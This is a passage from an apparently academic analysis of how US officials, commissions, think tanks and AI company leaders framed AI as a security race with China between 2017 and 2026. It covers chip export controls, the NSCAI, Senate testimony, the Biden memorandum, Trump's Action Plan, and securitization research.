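Allen had already co-written the best-known early study with Taniel Chan. They produced it at Harvard's Belfer Center in July 2017 for the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies and was then directed by Jason Matheny. They ranked AI with nuclear weapons, aircraft, computers and biotechnology as a technology that could transform national security. They argued that government policy should preserve American technological leadership, support peaceful uses and reduce the risk of catastrophe. They recommended war games and more research money, but also dedicated AI safety organizations in the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and a study of which uses of AI treaties should restrict. They evidently saw no conflict between preserving American leadership and reducing the risks of AI.

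Kania drew her evidence about China from Chinese military journals and speeches. She first testified on the subject to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in February 2017 and published *Battlefield Singularity* at CNAS that November. She found that officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, expected a shift to "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI would be as central as information technology already was. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who ran the military's science and technology commission, warned that "whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted". Some PLA writers imagined a battlefield "singularity", when combat would move too fast for human decisions.

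But Kania found no formal PLA strategy for AI, and she suspected that PLA officers disagreed with one another. She cited LinkedIn data from early 2017 showing 850,000 AI workers in the United States and 50,000 in China. PLA researchers had closely followed Work's Third Offset and feared that an American breakthrough would leave the PLA a generation behind, as it had been in information technology. Kania urged Washington to fund more research, recruit talent more effectively and look for ways to limit the dangers of an arms race.

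Work's strategy had therefore helped produce the Chinese interest that Americans then cited as a reason for urgency. An essay from the Hoover Institution describes the same pattern in civilian policy, where AlphaGo and the first American steps toward a national AI strategy seem to have increased Beijing's fear of falling behind. The Chinese programs could still pose a threat. China had been modernizing its forces for decades and would probably have adopted AI anyway, though perhaps more slowly.

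Specialists disagreed about the military importance of AI when Congress took up the subject. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018) opened with the Chinese plan and Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI would become "the ruler of the world". It also reported that opinions varied widely on how much AI would change combat, and that a few analysts expected hardly any effect.

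### Early objections to race talk

Most of the objections came from people who studied the same subject, often in the same institutions. In a 2018 paper, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, researchers at Cambridge, distinguished three dangers. Talk of a race could harm cooperation even if no race existed, because it casts other countries as opponents. A real race could lead developers to neglect safety. Victory could put too much power in the winner's hands. The first point was the most original, because it meant that officials could do damage just by talking about a race.

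In *Foreign Affairs* in 2018, Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding objected to treating AI as a zero-sum contest between the United States and China. They pointed to Chinese researchers who train and stay in the United States, and to companies and laboratories that work across both countries. Ding's earlier index of national AI capacity, which covered hardware, data, research and commercial activity, gave China about half the American score. Heather Roff, a philosopher who worked on military AI, rejected the arms-race label in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2019, arguing that AI is not itself a weapon.

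Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger and Pentagon official who ran the technology program at CNAS, had interviewed Schmidt on stage and written the preface to Kania's report. In 2019 he warned that governments that believed they were in a race would rush untested systems into service, making everyone less safe. He thought this was a greater danger than falling behind.

Schmidt had given the usual answer in 2017: "we know what they are doing: they have announced their strategy!" Security officials could add that Xi Jinping had told the PLA to close the gap with the United States, and that Chinese law and policy gave the military access to civilian technology. A change of vocabulary in Washington would not have altered these facts, which show that Americans did not invent the competition. But they do not settle Scharre's objection, because he accepted that China was a serious competitor and disputed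 which response was safest. The official reply also relied on a published plan as a measure of capability, and Ding's comparison is most useful on this point.

### CSET and the case for controlling chips

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had made AI risk one of its main causes, gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Matheny, who had left IARPA, became its director. His first staff included a former China specialist from the Central Intelligence Agency, a former Pentagon cyber planner, and Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy and was one of the critics of talk of an AI race.

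Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding the center fit poorly with the race framing. In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019), it drew on an argument by Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, that national security officials were often "overly focused on technological superiority", which does nothing to prevent accidents. It added that pursuing superiority single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races worse. The grant was meant to give officials advisers who understood these risks.

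CSET's most consequential early work, Khan's *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (2019), nevertheless described a way to hold China back by cutting off its supply of chipmaking equipment. Advanced AI chips require photolithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sold the most advanced type, at more than $100 million each, and only ASML and Nikon of Japan sold the next best. Khan argued that if the Netherlands, Japan and the United States stopped supplying equipment, Chinese factories would eventually be unable to make chips with features smaller than 90 nanometers, while leading AI chips used features of 16 nanometers or smaller.

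Khan also listed the drawbacks of controls: equipment makers earned between 15 and 30 percent of their revenue in China, some might move to countries without controls, and Beijing might retaliate. He suggested that the three governments could deny license applications by default. *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 CSET paper, advised controlling chipmaking equipment before chips, because blocking chips first would give China a reason to build its own factories while it could still buy the equipment. It called controls on general AI software unnecessary.

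Earlier speakers had called China a rival, and CSET identified something specific the government could do about it. The center's influence also grew through its staff. When CSET announced a new grant that raised its total funding above $100 million, it reported that by its third year it had more than 50 employees and had produced over 120 reports, and that former staff worked at the National Security Council and in Congress.

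### The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

Congress created the commission in section 1051 of the 2019 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense law, which Trump signed in August 2018. Senators Joni Ernst, a Republican, and Catherine Cortez Masto, a Democrat, had proposed it in the U.S. Senate's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018). Congress took it as given that AI should be advanced, and asked the commission for ways to do so that would "comprehensively address the national security and defense needs of the United States".

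Leaders of six congressional committees' Republican and Democratic sides chose twelve of the fifteen members. The secretary of defense chose two and the secretary of commerce one. Schmidt became chair and Work vice chair. The others were:

- Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google, whose companies sold computing services to the government or wanted to
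- Matheny of CSET, and Chris Darby and Gilman Louie, the current and former heads of In-Q-Tel, the intelligence agencies' investment firm
- Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, William Mark of the research institute SRI, Kenneth Ford and José-Marie Griffiths, who led a research institute and a university
- Katharina McFarland, a former Pentagon procurement official, and Mignon Clyburn, a former telecommunications regulator

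Yll Bajraktari, the executive director, ran a staff that included people on loan from government agencies. In his *Letter from the Executive Director*, he describes hundreds of meetings and nearly universal agreement that AI was powerful, that the country urgently needed to invest in it, and that democratic principles should guide its use.

In its interim report of November 2019, the commission warned that the rise of AI and the return of great-power competition together threatened America's position as the world's engine of innovation (quoted in the lawyer Abdelhady's article on chip controls). The final report was due in October 2020, according to a briefing paper that NSCAI (2020) released after a lawsuit, but Congress extended the deadline to March 2021. In the meantime the commission sent Congress recommendations every few months, so some became law before the final report was finished.

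#### The final report

In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* in the final report of 1 March 2021, Schmidt and Work told Americans that their country was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They called China a peer in many areas of AI and the leader in some applications, and concluded that "we must win the AI competition". They also described a contest of values, because the Chinese government used AI for surveillance and repression. Work's Brussels speech had focused on protecting the ability to deter a war, but he and Schmidt now wanted to protect the country's prosperity, security and political freedom.

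The letter comes close to the pattern Wæver described. Schmidt and Work repeated a remark by Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, that leaders have the most freedom to act when they know least, to argue for making large decisions before the facts were known. They asked readers to put aside ordinary budget objections because this was "not a time for abstract criticism of industrial policy". They cited as a precedent the interstate highway system, which Eisenhower and a Democratic Congress began in 1956 with $10 billion. But they mostly asked for money, training and new offices, which Congress grants by ordinary votes.

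The commission's main recommendations were to make the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies "AI-ready" by 2025, to put a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, and to found a Digital Service Academy that would train civil servants for free in return for five years' work. The commission also wanted the United States to stay two generations ahead of China in chips, because one plant in Taiwan, 110 miles from the Chinese coast, made most of the world's best chips. The War Zone's *U.S. ‘Not Prepared To Defend Or Compete’ With China On AI* (2021) reported that research was to receive $32 billion a year by 2026, or $40 billion including defense research.

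The commission also proposed some safeguards against AI's risks. It asked Congress to require the FBI and the intelligence agencies to publish assessments of the risks and effects of their AI systems, and it recommended independent testing centers and a way for people to appeal decisions that AI had influenced, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSCAI Final Report Prioritizes U.S. Global Competition*. These safeguards applied to the government's own use of AI and would bind private companies only if a later Congress extended them.

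#### Autonomous weapons

The commission opposed a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons. It argued that governments could not agree on a definition or verify compliance, and that Russia and China would probably cheat. It considered such weapons lawful if their makers had tested them properly and a human commander had authorized their use. But it warned that their "global, unchecked use" could cause a conflict to escalate by accident. It recommended common standards for testing and use, and talks with Russia and China about crises. It also recommended a rule that only humans may authorize a nuclear attack, which the United States should ask Russia and China to adopt too.

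Campaigners saw the same danger as a reason for a treaty. The commission's strongest point against one is that compliance would be hard to verify, because an inspector cannot tell from the outside whether a drone's software leaves the last decision to a person. Its objection that governments would cheat is weaker, since cheating would also undermine the nuclear promise that the commission wanted from both governments.

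#### Testimony, law and policy

Four members of the commission testified to a House Armed Services subcommittee in September 2020. According to the House transcript, the member who opened the hearing called it "a commission created by this committee". The committee's leaders had also helped to choose the commissioners. On 12 March 2021 Schmidt presented the final report to a joint hearing of two House subcommittees and asked for national computing facilities "so more than the top five companies have the resources to innovate".

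Congress and two administrations treated the recommendations very unevenly.

| Recommendation | What followed |
|---|---|
| Spend about $35 billion on American chip factories | Congress created a subsidy program in January 2021 and funded it in August 2022, with $39 billion for factories. |
| Join the Netherlands and Japan in denying China advanced lithography machines | The Commerce Department restricted equipment sales in October 2022, and both allies added controls in 2023. |
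| Give universities and start-ups shared computing power | Congress ordered a plan in January 2021, and the National Science Foundation opened a pilot in January 2024. |
| Raise civilian AI research to $32 billion a year | Four senators from both parties endorsed the figure in May 2024, but Congress did not provide the money. |
| Create a Technology Competitiveness Council | Biden set up no such council, and neither did Trump. |
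| Found a Digital Service Academy | In December 2022 Congress created a scholarship program with a similar name for students at existing universities. |
| Reserve the use of nuclear weapons to humans | The Pentagon adopted the principle in its 2022 nuclear review, and Biden and Xi affirmed it in November 2024. |

The commission's clearest direct influence was on the defense law of December 2022, which required the White House budget office to consider the commission's recommended practices when writing rules for federal agencies' use of AI. On other policies, the commission was one of several influences. Bartley (2025), in *China's AI Development Trajectory*, credits its advice on "choke points" with shaping the Innovation and Competition Act of 2021, which passed the Senate but never became law. Congress enacted a narrower version the next year as the CHIPS and Science Act. But senators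 had proposed the chip subsidies in June 2020, after the pandemic had exposed weak supply chains, and chip companies lobbied hard for them. The Trump administration had also pressed the Dutch government to block a sale of ASML's best machine to China before the commission finished its work.

Measures that had an industry's support or exploited a specific Chinese weakness generally did better than new institutions that would have taken some authority from existing agencies.

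### The Special Competitive Studies Project

The commission closed in October 2021, as the law required. That month Schmidt used his own money to launch a private, nonprofit successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, with Bajraktari as chief executive. It was modeled on the Special Studies Project, which Nelson Rockefeller, later vice president, started in 1956 and Kissinger directed. Rockefeller's panel called for higher military spending in January 1958, weeks after the press reported the Gaither committee's conclusions, and added to growing fears of a missile gap.

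Work joined the new project's board of advisers, as did Mac Thornberry, who had chaired the House Armed Services Committee when Congress created the commission. The project extended the commission's argument from AI to chips, biotechnology, energy and manufacturing, and described the years to 2030 as the critical period in the competition with China. It published its first major report in September 2022. Since 2024 it has held a large annual exhibition in Washington where companies show their products to officials. Unlike the commission, it has no closing date and is not subject to freedom-of-information law.

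## Speeches, testimony and strategies on frontier AI, 2022 to 2026

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, spoke at a summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project on 16 September 2022. Robert Work had wanted the armed forces to adopt AI before their rivals did, while Sullivan talked about the industry behind the technology, especially its chips. Over the next four years, officials and company executives extended the argument by tying American security to who built the most capable models.

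### Sullivan and the size of the lead

Washington had long aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of competitors in key technologies, an approach Sullivan called a "sliding scale". In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he dropped that approach for memory chips and for advanced logic chips, which do the calculating, saying "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Eighteen months earlier, Schmidt and Work's commission had still recommended a lead of two generations. A country can reach a fixed lead by improving its own products, but when it wants the largest possible lead, slowing its rival helps as much as speeding up.

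Sullivan cited Russia as evidence that export controls could be "a new strategic asset" that wore down an enemy's forces over time. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies cut off much of Russia's supply of advanced technology, and Sullivan said the Russians had resorted to putting dishwasher chips in military equipment. Russia kept buying Western chips through third countries in the following years, which weakened his example.

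Sullivan said American technological leadership was under threat from an unnamed "competitor that is determined to overtake" it. He asked Congress to fund the research it had authorized and offered to work with it on attracting foreign scientists. He said little about AI itself, which he grouped with microelectronics and quantum computing as one of three vital families of technology, alongside biotechnology and clean energy. Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales of AI chips to China, and at the end of November OpenAI released ChatGPT.

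### Altman and Amodei before the Senate

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified about rules for AI to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. The senators mostly worried about harm to Americans at home. According to the official record, the committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a fake recording of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He listed fraud, disinformation and discrimination, and called job losses perhaps his biggest nightmare. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, asked whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb. In his opening statement he mentioned China only as one of the places developing AI.

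Altman suggested that the government require licenses and tests for models above a certain level of capability. In written evidence, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he also asked officials to consider international oversight bodies. He told the senators that "U.S. leadership is critical" because developers should build powerful AI with democratic values in mind. Neither Altman nor Blumenthal used American leadership as an argument against regulation, and Blumenthal said that the country could lead the world in technology through safeguards.

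The other two witnesses objected to Altman's position for opposite reasons. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, rather than the technology itself. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI entrepreneur, doubted that the companies would keep their promises with so much money at stake. He pointed out that OpenAI had begun by promising to benefit humanity without needing to make a profit and now depended largely on Microsoft. Marcus wanted independent scientists to test models before release, and a neutral international body for AI safety like CERN, the European physics laboratory.

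Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified to the same subcommittee ten weeks later. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he warned of "extraordinarily grave threats to US national security" within two to three years. He was most worried about biological weapons. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could supply the specialized knowledge that attackers lack. It found that existing models could fill in some of the missing steps, but unreliably. Amodei expected later models to fill in all of them unless developers added safeguards. He noted that Jason Matheny, by then head of RAND, had raised similar concerns with the Senate in March.

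Amodei based his forecast on estimates that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and that training methods were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these rates imply that the effective computing power behind the best models was growing about 6- to 20-fold a year. Two of the three factors concern chips, so whoever controls the chip supply has strong influence over progress.

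Amodei asked Congress to do three things:

- Secure the supply chain, from chipmaking machines to the finished models on companies' servers.
- Make new models pass safety tests before release, even if this meant "a substantial slowdown in AI development".
- Pay for better ways to measure what models can do, because the science of testing them was in its infancy.

Amodei argued that keeping chips from rivals would give the country "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies" without losing its lead. He treated foreign adversaries as a threat and his own industry as a source of risk. His argument depends on export controls preserving the lead and on the government then being willing to give up some of that lead to impose safety rules. Officials could easily accept the case for export controls and ignore the case for safety rules.

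His forecast held up fairly well. In May 2025, 22 months after his testimony, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Anthropic had not proved that the model could do so, but this was the kind of change he had predicted.

### Aschenbrenner's case for winning

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the OpenAI team that studied how to control superhuman AI, published "Situational Awareness", a book-length online manuscript. He expected AGI as soon as 2027, and Lawfare reported that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same idea. He wrote the manuscript for people in San Francisco who he thought were ignoring the security side of AI, but many people in Washington read it too.

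In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argued that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He expected an intelligence explosion to produce superintelligence, after which billions of automated scientists would squeeze a century of military progress into less than a decade. He used the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead could do. The American-led coalition, which he put 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq, won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and might allow the leader to find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons.

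Aschenbrenner disagreed with the many people in the industry who assumed that export controls had put China out of the contest. Chinese factories could already make chips with 7-nanometer technology, which he considered good enough for AI. Over the previous decade, China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total, so it could probably power larger data centers. It could also steal American algorithms, because the laboratories guarded them badly. He asked the laboratories to lock down their secrets at once, and he predicted that the US government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

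Safety was part of his argument for racing. He reasoned that developers might need to delay for six months at a critical moment to make sure they could control their systems, and that a country could do this without losing its lead if it was two years ahead but not if it was two months ahead. He considered a treaty unrealistic because any government that understood the technology would be too afraid of falling behind to keep one.

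There are several weak points in this reasoning:

- The coalition in the Gulf had decades to build its weapons and train its crews. A lead of a year or two in AI would matter as much only if software could quickly become factories, weapons and trained units. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that unknown frictions might slow this down.
- The fear that he expected to break a treaty could also stop the leader from pausing. A government would have to be sure that its lead was large, and rivals would have every reason to hide their progress.
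- He cited the agreement to limit the spread of nuclear weapons as proof that American leadership works. But the United States negotiated the 1968 treaty with the Soviet Union, which by then had a large missile force of its own.

Aschenbrenner also admitted that he did not know what China's leaders intended, but said Americans should assume an all-out Chinese effort to build AGI. That assumption is prudent if underestimating a rival would be fatal, but acting on it can also create a race that would not otherwise have happened.

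His chapter fits the pattern Wæver described more closely than anything by Sullivan or Work. But he held no office, so Floyd would call it a securitizing request.

### Altman's "no third option"

Seven weeks after Aschenbrenner's manuscript appeared, Altman published an essay in *The Washington Post*. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat* (Ma, 2024) quotes it at length. Altman wrote that the world could have AI shaped by the United States and its allies or AI shaped by authoritarian governments, and that "there is no third option". He warned that authoritarian governments could force companies to hand over users' data and develop new cyberweapons. He called for stronger security to protect the lead, many more data centers and power plants, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international bodies to set norms.

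Altman's four requests did not include the license for powerful models that he had proposed to the Senate fourteen months earlier. According to GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, the essay's general message was that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself. Altman had also mentioned democratic values and American leadership in 2023, but in the essay they became his main argument, and he gave less emphasis to the dangers of the technology itself. OpenAI stood to gain from much of what he asked for, particularly the data centers and power plants. That does not make his argument wrong, but it is a reason to look for evidence from people who had less at stake.

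A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had strengthened its own ties to the security agencies by appointing to its board Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the NSA until that February.

### The October 2024 memorandum

On 24 October 2024, the Biden administration issued a national security memorandum on AI that put frontier models at the center of its security policy. Biden's order on AI the year before had called for the memorandum, and Sullivan announced it to officers and officials at the National Defense University in Washington. *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls the nearly 40-page document "by far the most comprehensive articulation yet" of American policy on AI and national security.

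In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Biden wrote that large general-purpose models were a "paradigm shift" that had happened mostly outside government. He warned that the country risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" if agencies did not use them quickly and with safeguards. His three aims were to lead the world in developing safe AI, use powerful AI for national security, and build international rules for it. He told agencies to protect AI companies from spies, help foreign specialists get visas, and speed up permits for data centers and clean energy.

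In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), Sullivan shared Work's concern with adoption. He warned that competitors with weaker models could still win if they put them to use faster, and compared this to having the best team but losing because it never took the field. Work had talked about software for particular military tasks, such as finding targets, while Sullivan talked about general-purpose commercial models. The military argument now depended on the companies that built these models, so the government had a security interest in their success.

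Sullivan was unusually open about not knowing how fast AI would progress. Some experts had told him that it would improve exponentially within the decade, and others that it had reached a plateau or soon would. He wanted policy to prepare for both possibilities, whereas Aschenbrenner had built his case on the faster forecast.

Sullivan also argued that safety rules would "enable us to move faster, not slow us down", because soldiers and officials hesitate to use systems they don't trust. He compared the rules to the safety standards that had allowed early trains to run faster. The railroad example supports him, though Congress had to pass a law in 1893 to make companies install air brakes and automatic couplers. Biden's memorandum relied on companies to volunteer their models for testing by the AI Safety Institute, a new office in the Commerce Department. The institute was to check whether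 models could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, or could act autonomously in dangerous ways.

Sullivan supported both competing with China and holding talks with it. He said that American and Chinese experts had met in Geneva in May to discuss the risks of AI, but that the meeting did not reduce his concern about China's use of AI for repression. In a later interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he summed up the approach as "compete like hell, but intensively manage that competition".

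### A Manhattan Project for AGI

Less than four weeks later, on 19 November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission went much further, urging Congress to set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This was the top recommendation out of 32, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. The commission described AGI as systems that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". It wanted Congress to authorize the government to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and it wanted the Pentagon to give the project top priority for supplies.

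The commissioners saw a threat to America's position in the world. One of them, Jacob Helberg, who was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of the military software company Palantir, argued that the first countries to exploit a new technology can shift the global balance of power. The commission went further than Biden, who had spoken of AI in general, by setting AGI as a goal.

A journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter objected that the commission was calling for a militarized race on "threadbare evidence". The main question is whether China was trying to build AGI first, and the mixed evidence on its intentions did not show that it was. The Manhattan Project shows the danger of assuming that a rival is racing. American scientists were trying to build the bomb before Germany, but the German army had given up on building one in 1942. American investigators learned this only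 in late 1944, when the project was too far along to stop. Supporters of the commission's proposal can reply that nobody could have known in 1942, and that losing would have been catastrophic.

The commission's proposal resembled the Manhattan Project more in name than in method, since the original was a secret government program run by the army and the commissioners proposed to pay private companies. In an interview with the commission's vice chair, Randall Schriver, and Commissioner Michael Kuiken, Axios (2025) observed that both political parties wanted to outcompete China while Washington planned little regulation of the industry.

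### DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model and was free to download. A week later, American stocks lost more than $1 trillion in value. Meyer (2025) reported that the new administration seemed as surprised as investors were.

In a speech to House Republicans, Trump called R1 a "wake-up call for our industries" but also said it could be "very much a positive development", because American companies might learn to build AI for less money too, according to The Hill's *Trump*. The "wake-up call" remark became much better known.

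The investor Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* reported that the phrase spread quickly. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favors light regulation, repeated the comparison in testimony to the House (2025) and said that his "worst fears came true" that January. Unlike the Soviet Union, which put a satellite in orbit before the United States could, DeepSeek had matched a type of model that OpenAI had announced four months earlier. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* rejected the Sputnik comparison and instead called R1 a new chapter in the race.

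Politicians and analysts also drew opposite conclusions about chips from R1. CSIS thought it showed how quickly Chinese companies could work around export controls, while the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP thought it showed that the controls were too weak. In *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Call For Tightening Export Controls on Chips* (2025), they urged the new national security adviser to consider restricting the chips DeepSeek used and to stop shipments through third countries. DeepSeek's founder had given their view some support in 2024, when he said his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money.

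DeepSeek confirmed Aschenbrenner's warning that China could compete. It also weakened the case for a decisive lead, because a smaller company with fewer chips had caught up within months.

### Vance in Paris and the companies' requests

Vice President JD Vance spoke to heads of government and executives at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. Britain had started the series in 2023 as a summit on AI safety, and Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity instead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes his warning that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He also accused authoritarian governments of stealing AI and using it for military purposes, spying and propaganda. He asked European governments to loosen their rules and to be wary of partnerships with such regimes. The United States did not sign the summit's declaration.

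Vance suspected that large companies asked for safety rules to protect themselves from smaller competitors. That is a reasonable objection to licensing, which costs a start-up far more, relative to its size, than it costs OpenAI. The objection is weaker for tests that only the most expensive models would have to pass.

The White House then invited suggestions for a national AI plan, and the largest companies replied in March. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google described a "global AI competition" in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome". Both wanted freedom to train models on copyrighted material and federal rules that would override state AI laws. OpenAI presented copyright as a security issue, arguing that Chinese developers would use the same material without permission. Google also complained that Biden's last export rules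 burdened American cloud companies too heavily.

Anthropic agreed that the country was in a contest, but it asked for tighter chip controls and government tests of new models for dangerous capabilities, much as Amodei had in 2023. Each company cited competition with China in support of policies that suited its own beliefs and business. Google sells cloud computing around the world, so export rules cost it money, and Anthropic had made safety its main purpose.

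At a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" on 8 May 2025, the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, questioned Altman and executives from Microsoft, the chip designer AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave. Altman said that making companies get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous for American leadership. At his first hearing two years earlier, whose title ended "Rules for Artificial Intelligence", he had suggested licenses for the most powerful models. The two statements do not flatly contradict each other, because licensing a few systems is narrower than requiring approval for all of them, but he had clearly changed his emphasis.

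Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the committee that the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted. He meant adoption by customers, whereas Work had been concerned with adoption by the armed forces.

### The Action Plan and the change of administration

Smith's idea became official in July 2025, when the White House published its AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race". Trump's advisers compared the contest to the space race. They expected the country with the largest AI ecosystem to set the world's AI standards and gain "broad economic and military benefits". To protect American prosperity and military strength, they asked federal agencies to carry out more than 90 measures.

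| Subject | Biden's memorandum, October 2024 | Trump's Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main goal | Lead the world in safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Have the largest AI ecosystem and set global standards |
| Chips | Build the most advanced chips and protect their supply | Sell complete American AI systems to allies and enforce controls on China more strictly |
| Testing | Voluntary tests for misuse, dangerous autonomy and, in some cases, discrimination | Tests for national security risks, in partnership with developers |
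| Regulation | Protect rights and privacy in the government's own use of AI | Remove federal rules that hinder AI and steer funds away from states with strict laws |
| Foreign specialists | Treat their entry as a national security priority | No proposal to admit more |
| Electricity | Faster permits, especially for clean energy | Faster permits and reliable power, without climate goals |

The Trump administration kept much of its predecessor's argument. Both administrations said that the United States must lead, treated advanced chips as the main means of staying ahead, and named China as the chief rival. Both worried about theft from American laboratories and about models that could help make biological weapons. Trump's advisers also called for research into making AI systems easier to understand and control.

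The main change was in how officials thought about safety. Sullivan had argued that safety rules helped the country compete, while Vance treated them as a threat to the industry. The administration's Action Plan kept the parts of safety that concerned foreign enemies and weapons and mostly dropped those that concerned discrimination and misinformation. The administration had already renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. This shift is roughly what securitization theory predicts, though Trump's general dislike of regulation would also explain it.

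People who wanted to sell chips to China also drew new arguments from the idea of a large ecosystem. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a paper from American Global Strategies, the consultancy that Trump's former national security adviser Robert O'Brien co-founded, starts from the Action Plan's sentence about ecosystems. It argues that whoever has the largest ecosystem will have a significant presence in the Chinese market, and that controls on general-purpose AI technology may no longer be useful. The firm's goal of the largest possible share of the world's customers conflicts with Sullivan's earlier goal of the largest possible lead over China in chips whenever a Chinese company wants to buy them.

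### Hearings and manifestos of 2026

Race framing was routine in Congress by 2026. On 11 June the Senate Banking Committee held a hearing called "AI and the American Dream", with "American Dominance" in its subtitle. Its chair, Tim Scott, said that the country could not let China gain a technological edge in AI, and Senator Jim Banks said that no contest mattered more for America's future, as Quaggin reported. Banks told the hearing that the leading nation would dominate the world economy and "command the high ground in military power". He did not need to explain which military task AI would improve, although Work had done so in Brussels ten years earlier.

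Brian Babin, the Republican chair of the House science committee, wrote in July that America's lead was not guaranteed. In *Trump sees the China threat* (2026), an opinion article for the *Washington Examiner*, he called for doing "whatever it takes" to win, through smart policy and without government control. Those positions are consistent only if winning never requires government control. During the missile gap, the government under Eisenhower and Kennedy ordered the missiles itself, and the US-China commission had wanted something similar for AGI.

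Company leaders disagreed more openly than politicians did. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes a series of rival statements at the end of July:

- Amodei asked for mandatory safety testing. He also wanted tighter controls on chips and on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. He said that both were helping China build powerful models that anyone can download, but he did not support a blanket ban.
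- Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for giving everyone access to "personal superintelligence". The danger he described was a future in which a few companies and governments controlled the technology.
- More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked Washington to create international tools for deliberately slowing development if AI began to advance beyond human control.

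According to Axios, Altman was trying to take both sides of this divide. Amodei's position had changed much less since 2023. He still wanted the government to hold China back and to regulate American companies, and by 2026 it had done far more of the first.

The employees based their request on the danger of the technology their own companies were building. It required other governments, including China's, to cooperate, an idea Aschenbrenner had dismissed as fanciful two years earlier. They made the request to the same officials who had spent four years hearing that the country must not slow down, and by September a slowdown had become a matter of public dispute.

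## Whether the claim was accepted by officials, the press and the public

People who described AI as a race with China had to persuade different audiences. Robert Work had to convince his Pentagon colleagues and the congressional commission had to convince Congress, while Sam Altman wrote for newspaper readers. In securitization theory, each of these claims is only an attempt to make AI a security issue until its audience accepts it. Researchers have looked for signs of acceptance in government documents and the press, and pollsters have asked the public directly.

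### Security language in official documents

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells collected 25 texts from US government bodies, scientific and technical organizations, CNN and The New York Times. They marked passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation". They applied the code "security" 1,367 times and "risk" 1,135 times, compared with 383 times for "threat" and 255 for "adversary".

Individual documents differed sharply. In the report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, "militarization" made up 10.67 percent of all codings and "regulation" 3.34 percent. In Biden's 2023 executive order, "militarization" made up 1.60 percent and "regulation" 20.32 percent. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also counted 696 references to China in the commission's report. They cite the interim report of November 2019, but 696 seems high for an interim report, so they may have coded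 the much longer final report of 2021 instead.

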